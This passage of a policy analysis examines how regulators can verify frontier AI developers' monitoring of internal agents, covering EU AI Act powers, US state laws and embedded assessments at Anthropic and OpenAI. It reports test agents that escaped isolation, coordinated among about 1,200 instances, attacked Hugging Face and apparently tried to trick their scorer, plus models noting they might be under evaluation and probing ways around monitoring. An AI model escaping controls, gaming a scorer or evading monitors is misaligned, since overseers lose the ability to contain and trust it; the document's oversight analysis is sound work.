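To settle the dispute, an investigator would want the drafts and messages from when OpenAI wrote the table, figures on how widely staff used the model, and the full test results. Outsiders have none of these. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the case may never decide what the framework required in February.

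### Disclosure

A disclosure rule requires a firm to publish information or send it to an authority, and leaves readers to decide how to respond. An official can easily check that a company has published a page about its monitoring, but to check that the page is true, the official needs the same agent lists and alert logs as under the other forms of rule.

Companies can game disclosure through definitions. A company could accurately claim to monitor "all agents" if it defined "agent" in a way that left out the riskiest ones. Companies can also avoid learning things they would have to report.

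The Hugging Face attack shows that a company can comply fully with the law and still tell the state nothing about an attack. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because it fell outside the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI could not have reported the attack promptly anyway, since Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

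According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the California Attorney General's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has been transparent, and no court has tested the allegations.

In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would then have to look for incidents as well as report them.

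The proposal does not specify the form of the duty, and the choice could affect competition. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's request might help it keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. A rule that required OpenAI's type of monitoring system would probably create a larger obstacle than one that set a required result and let each company choose how to achieve it.

### Prior approval

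A rule that requires prior approval gives the company a strong reason to produce the evidence itself, because it cannot act until the regulator is satisfied. Under the other forms, the company can act first, and the regulator has to find the violation afterwards.

Drug licensing in the United States gradually put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Amendments in 1962 made manufacturers wait for approval and also prove, through adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug worked. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the drug stays off the market, whereas in an ordinary enforcement case missing evidence usually helps the company.

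Manufacturers pay for the trials, but the FDA still needs doctors and statisticians who can find weaknesses in the results, and it needs to know about trials that went badly. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 FDA-registered trials of 12 antidepressants. The agency judged 51% of them positive, but 94% of the trials in the published literature appeared positive. Someone reading only the journals would have thought the drugs worked more reliably than the full set of trials showed.

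An AI developer could similarly test its monitoring software ten times and submit only the best result. To prevent this, a regulator could require companies to register each test before running it and to report every result. It could also choose some of the planted actions itself and keep them secret.

Belfield describes how approval might develop for AI. Governments would first require notice of large training runs, then a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already prepare safety cases. Eventually a developer might need permission to start a training run and again to release the finished model. Companies can use agents internally after training but before release, so the monitoring duty would need an additional approval before large-scale internal use.

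Approval fits drugs better than agents. A pill that passed its trials has the same ingredients a year later, while a company may change an agent's model, tools and permissions every week. The regulator would have to decide which changes need a new application. A company could then avoid a new application by making many small changes, or by dividing a large deployment into several that each fall below the threshold.

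*Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that preventive rules are most valuable when harm is difficult or impossible to reverse, but that they require officials to predict the harm and may restrict too much. If a rule requires approval, a regulator without enough skilled staff would either delay harmless projects or approve applications it had not properly examined.

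### Regulating models or companies

Legislators also have to decide which developers the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that coverage should depend on a characteristic of the company, such as its spending, rather than of its models or their uses. They suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general AI.

They mainly object to rules that cover models above a certain amount of training computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations, yet it outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, partly because it used more computation to answer each question. Training computation is also difficult to measure, because officials would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training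 data. Developers would have reason to argue for whichever answer kept a model just below the threshold.

A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid these calculations, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. Rules on how AI is used would apply to a vast number of ordinary businesses, and users can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

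Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that are not tied to any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, or miss an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. Many small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. If the monitoring duty applied only to models above a threshold, it could leave out smaller models in the same group of agents, while a company-wide duty could cover the whole group.

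A company-based trigger makes it easier for a regulator to tell who is covered, because reading a company's accounts is easier than reconstructing a training run. Compliance may become harder to check, because the duties can extend to staff vetting, internal governance and every system the company runs.

One objection is that companies could split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The state AI laws, which combine a computation threshold with a revenue threshold, similarly guard against this by counting affiliates' revenue.

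A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leading companies would still need special oversight in that case, because the newest risks would probably appear there first. For the other companies, they admit they have no very good answer. They consider separate rules for a manageable group of smaller developers, but doubt these would work for long. They also consider restricting possession of powerful models, though they worry about the effect on personal liberty, and investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

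## Legal powers to demand information

Most of the evidence about whether a developer follows a safety rule is in the company's own records. Companies share some of it willingly, but a company that has neglected its monitoring has the most reason to withhold it. A regulator therefore also needs a legal right to the evidence. The EU has created specific powers for this, ranging from requesting documents to having officials test the model themselves. The US states ask for regular reports and otherwise depend on the general investigative powers of their Attorneys General.

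### What the company must have on file

The EU requires providers to write technical documentation for each general-purpose model before any official asks for it. The documentation must include details of how they developed the model, and they must give it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. National regulators who need the documentation can ask the AI Office to obtain it for them.

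Providers of the most advanced models must also record serious incidents and test their models for weaknesses and misuse, and they cannot use the exemptions from documentation duties available for some open-source models. They must notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains. Officials can therefore learn of a model before its launch.

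These duties are useful because a regulator cannot obtain a record that nobody made. But technical documentation mainly describes the model, so a company could accurately document how its monitoring software works without recording that one team had switched it off.

The AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025. It describes them as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers available where dialogue is not enough.

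### Requests for information

The first formal power is the request for information. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. That seems broad enough to cover a list of internal agents or a log of alerts, as long as these relate to a duty in the Act. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

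Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's authorized representatives or lawyers then reply, but the company remains responsible for its lawyers' mistakes.

Under Article 91, the company chooses who answers, so an official cannot insist on hearing from the engineer who switched the monitor off. Officials can partly make up for this by asking for the lists of running and monitored agents and comparing them, rather than asking whether the company monitors all its agents. But they need to know that both lists exist, which takes some familiarity with how developers work.

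### Testing the model

*Article 92* also lets the European Commission evaluate a model directly, but the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can do this when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when it needs to investigate large-scale risks from one of the most advanced models, particularly after a formal warning from the scientific panel. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts.

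Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, goes much further. It lets the European Commission demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have.

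The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for the evaluators' connection, which would stop a company from granting access that is too slow for thousands of test runs. The company must also remove any constraint that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, because a developer could otherwise read the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

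Outside experts need to be independent of the provider. The Commission has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has to give reasons.

These powers give officials deep access to a model and much less to the company around it. Testing could show that a model is good at evading monitoring software, but not how many of the company's agents were monitored in March. Before requesting access, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" about internal testing, safeguards and procedures, which bears more directly on the company's conduct. But Article 92 does not create a separate duty to answer questions in that dialogue, so officials who wanted the underlying records would probably have to request them under Article 91.

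The Commission normally has five years to fine a provider for a violation, but each request for information or model access restarts that period, up to a usual maximum of ten years. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to submit a written reply of up to 50 pages plus evidence.

### Entering offices and questioning staff

For general-purpose models, Commission officials have no power to enter a company's premises, interview its staff or seize its records, because neither Articles 91 and 92 nor the July rules provide for it. Officials may get access to hosting infrastructure, but the company provides it by a deadline set in advance.

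The Commission has stronger powers when it investigates cartels. Under Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for EU competition cases, inspectors can arrive at a company's offices unannounced, examine and copy records in any format, seal rooms, and ask employees to explain facts and documents. They usually leave the original records in place. With a national court's permission, they can search other places, including directors' homes. Surprise is important because a cartel member that expects a visit can delete its messages. By contrast, an AI developer that receives a request for information has days or weeks to decide what to include.

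The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave the AI Office similar powers over AI systems, the products built on models. Its new article on inspections, *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), allows officials to enter business premises in the Union, examine and copy records, seal premises, and ask staff for oral explanations. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those in competition law.

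The new article covers systems from the company or corporate group that developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is a system, while the GPT model underneath it is a general-purpose model. An inspection that began with ChatGPT might well turn up records about the model. Article 75a restricts the use of such records to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, so the Commission could argue that it may use them in a case about the model. A developer would probably reply that this gets around the limits on the Commission's powers over models.

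Inspections are also limited to premises in the Union, while most of the leading developers are American. Inspectors visiting a company's sales office in Dublin might find few of the engineers who run its internal agents.

Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to keep data and documents. This would help preserve logs that engineers normally delete after a few weeks. Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission no equivalent power, so the most useful logs may have been deleted by the time it asks about a model.

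### The first requests

The AI Office first used Article 91 in August 2026, most likely on the 24th, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that companies had received the requests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend.

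The European Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which it did not name. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the requests covered copyright and the safety and security of models, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports.

Mondaq describes two separate sets of questions. The safety questions, sent to some of the most advanced developers, covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how companies monitor them once they are on the market. The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. In Mätzler's slightly different account, providers of the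 most advanced models received additional questions about their extra duties. It is therefore unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

Whether the companies had to answer is also disputed. Mätzler reports that the document's title was "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to make an answer compulsory. Article 75a makes the same distinction for AI systems. Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply" the information. Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding and warns that companies could face fines for ignoring them. The wording of Article 91 supports this view, but a company that refused could cite the document's title in court.

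The Commission's public statements then became sharper. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It would need something like these environments to carry out many of the evaluations Article 92 allows.

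In October, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese (Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)). A request does not mean a company has broken the law, and Arab48 reported no penalties. By the start of December, the AI Office had opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on the models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

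These first requests show that the Commission could identify dozens of providers on three continents and send them formal questions within weeks, but they show little about how well it can check the answers. The monitoring questions, as Mondaq describes them, were about models on the market, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

### What the US states receive

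California, New York and Illinois rely on developers to send information at set times or after set events. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of risk from internal use.

Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California and New York require companies to file summaries of risk assessments, but not the test data, methods or logs behind them. They found no mechanism in either state's law for independently checking whether a summary is accurate. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. California's authorities can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, so someone with more expertise may eventually read them.

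New York also requires a large developer to register by filing a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. The statement identifies the company, but not the models and agents it runs internally.

The Attorneys General have stronger powers, mostly from older laws. California's can subpoena documents and testimony when investigating possible violations of state law. New York's can do so when investigating persistent fraud or illegality in business. The Illinois Attorney General has investigative powers under the state's consumer fraud law, although these are better suited to investigating a misleading safety claim than a badly run monitoring system. A company can challenge a subpoena in court, which may delay its response by months.

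In a lawsuit, each side can also demand documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could therefore produce documents and testimony that the state's AI law never required OpenAI to provide. The Attorney General's office says OpenAI has left questions about its agents unanswered, and a judge could order the company to answer any that are relevant to the case.

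The states get little information from routine reports, but a prosecutor who becomes suspicious can question the engineer who switched the monitor off. The European Commission can ask for much more detail without suspecting anyone, but for models it has to accept whichever representative the company chooses to answer its questions.

The EU also receives reports of some incidents that California's definition leaves out. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the model involved is never released.

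### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper compared the treatment of internal deployment in the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, the California and New York AI laws, and a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that can keep regulators from seeing in-house models.

It is unclear how far California and EU rules cover models that companies use only internally. California requires a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but the law never defines "extensively". A company could let 50 engineers use a new model every day and still call this development work. The EU AI Act's rules for models apply when a company places a model on the market, which may never happen with an in-house model. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most such models anyway. They rely on a recital, an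 explanatory passage at the start of the law, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's own use. This reading is reasonable, but recitals only guide interpretation, so a developer could contest a request for information about a model it had never released.

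**One-off assessments.** Suppose a company assesses an internal agent in January, then retrains it daily through February and connects it to new tools. By March the agent may be much more capable than the version the company assessed. California lets each company's framework set the criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures, so the company might treat every small change as too minor to require them. The EU's Code requires signatories to update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, and gives access to additional tools as an example, but the provider still decides what is material. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a related criticism, that the AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment.

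The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. However, officials would have to know which company to ask, and they would have no sign of a model that nobody outside the company has used. The EU's Code has a similar weakness. Signatories must submit a detailed report when they place a model on the market, but for in-house models officials mainly receive the company's general safety framework.

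Kwon and Casper studied the text of laws as of January 2026, before the EU had issued its procedural rules or made its first requests, so their paper cannot show what regulators learn in practice. It also somewhat overstates how hard it is to find the companies. Very few firms can afford to train a frontier model, regulators know most of their names, and New York and the EU now require developers to identify themselves.

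Finding out which models a known company uses internally is harder. The Commission could ask each leading developer to list every advanced model its staff had used in the past three months, with the number of users and the tools each model could control. Article 91 appears to allow such a request where the Commission needs the information to assess compliance. Officials could use the answers to make more detailed requests, but they would depend on each developer to report honestly.

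Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to decide which internal models a law should cover. The law could cover any model that does important work or has access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk well, but regulators would have trouble verifying what a company said about how it used its models. The law could instead apply once a company had used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. Regulators could check that more easily, but the threshold would include some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones.

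### Reasons to limit these powers

Developers have good reason to worry about handing over information, because their training methods and test results are valuable trade secrets and a leak could help a competitor. Kwon and Casper accept this but note that regulators in other high-stakes industries can verify companies' claims without making the details public.

The EU has fairly detailed rules to protect companies' confidential information. The Commission generally cannot disclose business secrets from its proceedings. When a company under investigation wants to see other firms' confidential documents in the case file, the Commission usually shows the unredacted versions only to named outside lawyers and experts. If one of these people joins that company or a competitor at any time up to three years after the investigation ends, the Commission must be told.

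Security is a harder problem, because every additional copy of a model's weights is one more that could be stolen. The Commission can avoid some of this risk by testing a model on the developer's own machines. The answers to its requests are also sensitive, since a file describing how the leading companies protect their weights would be very useful to a thief. The power to switch off logging also conflicts with security, because a company that keeps no record of an evaluator's actions may be unable to tell if someone has stolen the evaluator's password. A separate log under the Commission's control would reduce this danger without revealing the tests to the developer.

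Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential, can prevent a regulator from obtaining evidence. In competition cases, EU courts protect a company's communications with independent lawyers about its defence, but only if the lawyers are qualified in the European Economic Area. They do not protect advice from in-house lawyers, although US law generally does. An American developer could therefore have its legal department lead an incident review and then withhold the resulting analysis from a state investigator. The logs would not become privileged just because a lawyer had read them, which is another reason for regulators to ask for raw records.

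In EU competition cases, a company must supply facts and existing documents, but the courts do not let the Commission make it admit that it broke the law. The same principles would probably apply under the AI Act, since they come from general rights of defence.

Answering requests costs money and takes engineers away from other work, possibly including safety work. Large developers can manage this more easily than small ones. The Commission can extend a deadline if a company gives good reasons, and Article 91 limits requests for additional information to what is necessary to assess compliance. A regulator could also reduce the burden by first asking for a sample, such as one week's alerts from one computing cluster, and requesting more only if the sample suggested a problem.

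Apart from legal privilege and the right against self-incrimination, these concerns mostly affect how a regulator should collect and store evidence, and are weaker reasons to deny it the power to demand information.

### Which law can compel which evidence

The Attorneys General of the three states have different general powers to investigate and sue, which are listed in the last column below. The AI laws themselves require only the filings in the second-to-last column.

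| Evidence | EU, general-purpose models (Articles 91 and 92) | EU, AI systems under Article 75a | State AI laws, routine filings | State Attorneys General, subpoena or lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Yes | Yes | Yes: large developers publish their frameworks, with redactions | Yes |
| Test results | Yes, and the Commission can run its own tests | Yes | Summaries only | Yes, unless privileged |
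| Logs | Yes, if needed to assess compliance and if the company kept them | Yes, and the AI Office can order the company to keep them | No | Yes, if the company kept them |
| Model access | Yes, including weights and source code | Yes, access to the system and explanations of it | No | Probably only through a court case |
| Staff testimony | No: the company's representatives or lawyers answer | Yes, oral explanations during an inspection | No | Yes, including under oath |

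## Access to a developer's systems, staff and premises

A regulator that can demand records still has to know which ones to ask for, and those records describe systems it has never seen in use. Evaluators who work inside the company can watch those systems running. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices.

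Anthropic and OpenAI hosted the first of these assessments in 2026. Both companies took part voluntarily, and the evaluators came from nonprofits with no legal powers. Even so, their work is the best evidence so far of what an official could learn inside an AI company.

### What outside tests miss

Outside evaluators usually reach a model through an API, as customers do. They set it tasks and study its responses, which is a good way to measure what a finished model can do. But they learn very little about how the developer's own staff use it. A model that passes every test might be running inside the company with access to other models' weights and with its monitor switched off.

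To judge the monitoring, evaluators need to know whether it covers the agents that could do the most damage, whether it recognizes harmful actions, and whether anyone reads its alerts in time. A company's own figures may not be enough to establish this. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic escaped monitoring. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

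Outsiders also have difficulty judging what a company's AI agents have permission to do. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach. The others may need one, depending on what they can open, change or send, and evaluators can check that only by examining live settings and access records.

Evaluators who test only the released model also miss how it developed. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%. Further training can sometimes remove the visible signs of a problem without removing the problem, so a test of the final version might miss it.

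A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators. But companies change their internal systems constantly, so the developer would have to keep updating the copy, and the evaluators would struggle to confirm that it matched the original.

### One evaluator at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment was small. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that its staff member David Rein had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout.

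Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, though none severely undermined the main claims in the company's published risk report. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack. He suspected roughly 5 to 20 basic faults remained.

Much of his confidence depended on the agents having little information about how the monitoring worked. In one test, models had to sort good ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls from bad ones. The best model was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 90% for a human researcher on a smaller sample. This is reassuring only while models score this poorly, so someone would have to repeat the test on each new model.

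Anthropic fixed one fault, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, within 24 hours of its discovery. It had also patched some of the other weaknesses by the time METR announced the results. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version. The public got a short summary in March and more detailed findings in May, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI.

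Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account does not mention any test of whether Anthropic's staff acted on alerts. A review without such a test could have found the unmonitored agents in the earlier example, but not the alert that went unread for eleven days.

### Six days at OpenAI

The next assessment followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

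OpenAI used advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the models had done inside the affected networks, and asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the models' behaviour (OpenAI 2026, announced 29 July). Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist did the behaviour study. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

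The evaluators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, its planned repairs, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. A regulator would probably have wanted information on most of the excluded topics.

OpenAI initially invited the evaluators for two days, then invited them back twice, partly because the first data had gaps. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board. The evaluators estimated that this larger set included a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. If they had stopped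 after two days, they would have had to rely on the much smaller sample that OpenAI selected.

The evaluators also received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could request more data.

The evaluators had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. These agents made errors that the evaluators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the evaluators could not rule out that it had misled them.

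OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. The report includes a plan to strengthen the security of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and the company extended its monitoring to cover training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. The three evaluators did not check these repairs. But in October, METR published another assessment, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

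### Settling the terms

Charnock and colleagues set out seven matters for a developer and its evaluators to settle: scope, sources of information, duration, timing, contract terms, publication and escalation.

They recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment with their developers' intentions. As of September, they knew of no embedded assessment that had covered permissions and security controls, which are especially sensitive because a description of them would help an attacker.

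A regulator should gather evidence from live systems, staff and documents, because each can expose errors in the others. If a team at an AI company had switched off its monitor to meet a deadline, the company's documents would probably still describe complete coverage. The live system would show which agents the monitor missed, and an engineer could explain why the team had switched it off.

A fixed period is the easiest to plan, but evaluators may drop an unexpected lead to finish on time. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because developers change their agents and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Where this isn't feasible, they suggest periodic reviews that continue until the evaluators have met agreed criteria, with further reviews after serious incidents or major changes.

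If the company schedules a review, it may choose a time when it expects good results. A review triggered by an event depends on the company reporting that event. Unannounced checks better reflect ordinary conditions, but they are difficult to arrange when evaluators first need vetting, laptops and passwords. Evaluators who already work in the building have all of these, so keeping evaluators there continuously would make unannounced checks much easier to arrange.

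The contract should give evaluators a way to request more access, require them to disclose conflicts of interest, and protect them from legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. It should also ban payments that depend on the findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July and August assessment, though the evaluators used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Publication can range from nothing to a full account of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, and would let the developer remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it. OpenAI had broader rights over the Hugging Face report and could remove any non-public information beyond a general description of the assessment's scope and terms. In response, the evaluators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important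 to their conclusions except where noted. This may somewhat reassure readers who trust the evaluators, but they cannot check it.

Some agreements might include an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that a review took place. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company hide the worst results.

The parties need to decide who will be told if the company does not fix a serious problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend a named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body. They would add a government body later, because companies may refuse that condition while assessments remain voluntary. Until then, evaluators could know for months that a company was breaking its own framework, and the regulator would learn of it only from a report or a whistleblower.

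### Who counts as comparable staff?

"Access parity" means giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues compare evaluators with the company's internal risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers. Similarly, METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have access, including to training code, comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions" (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

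The standard is useful because a company would have to explain why it trusts its own researchers with a system but not vetted evaluators working under the same rules. The two sides also wouldn't have to list every database and tool in advance.

A company controls the parity standard because it decides what its employees can see. If it gives its own risk assessors little access, evaluators can have full parity with them and still learn very little. The Hugging Face review came close to this. OpenAI told the evaluators that the main model was unavailable to its own researchers too, so the evaluators had parity on that point but still could not test the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

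The choice of employee also makes a large difference. A senior alignment researcher may be able to run experiments on unreleased models but not see security alerts, and the reverse may be true of a security engineer. An investigator checking whether the company follows its framework might need both kinds of access, along with board minutes that neither employee can read, and so may need to see more than any single member of staff can.

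Employees also learn a lot informally. They read internal messages, overhear complaints and know which colleague to ask. Evaluators could lack all of this even if they had the same system access.

A contract could make parity harder to manipulate by naming the comparable jobs and listing what people in those jobs could access before the assessment was announced. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluators the reason. If evaluators also published the number and type of refusals, readers could judge whether the company was offering parity. A regulator could go further and define the access directly, based on the questions it needed to answer.

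### After the September commitments

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that his company would give an outside review team continuing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their companies to very little.

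Anthropic began carrying out its promise on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The six-person team has office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design.

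UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. But METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

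These terms largely match Amodei's promise. It is unclear how well they work in practice, because most of the details come from Anthropic. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but by early November it had not listed any report by the embedded team.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table combines Mother Jones' account with Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

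| Assessor at OpenAI | Work | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Assessment of model alignment | Narrower than METR had proposed; "agreed access" that OpenAI has not defined |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls | OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to, and can withhold information for security, technical or trade-secret reasons |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
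| Goodfire | Use of its tools to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", also undefined |

Goodfire's work sounds closer to helping OpenAI improve its models than to checking the company's claims about them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had pledged. According to HeadTopics' repost of the NPR story, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches it. This rule would probably make an engineer hesitate if they wanted to report quietly that a team had disabled its monitor. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read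 the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company for a statement about things they learn informally. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should learn about at least some of the restrictions.

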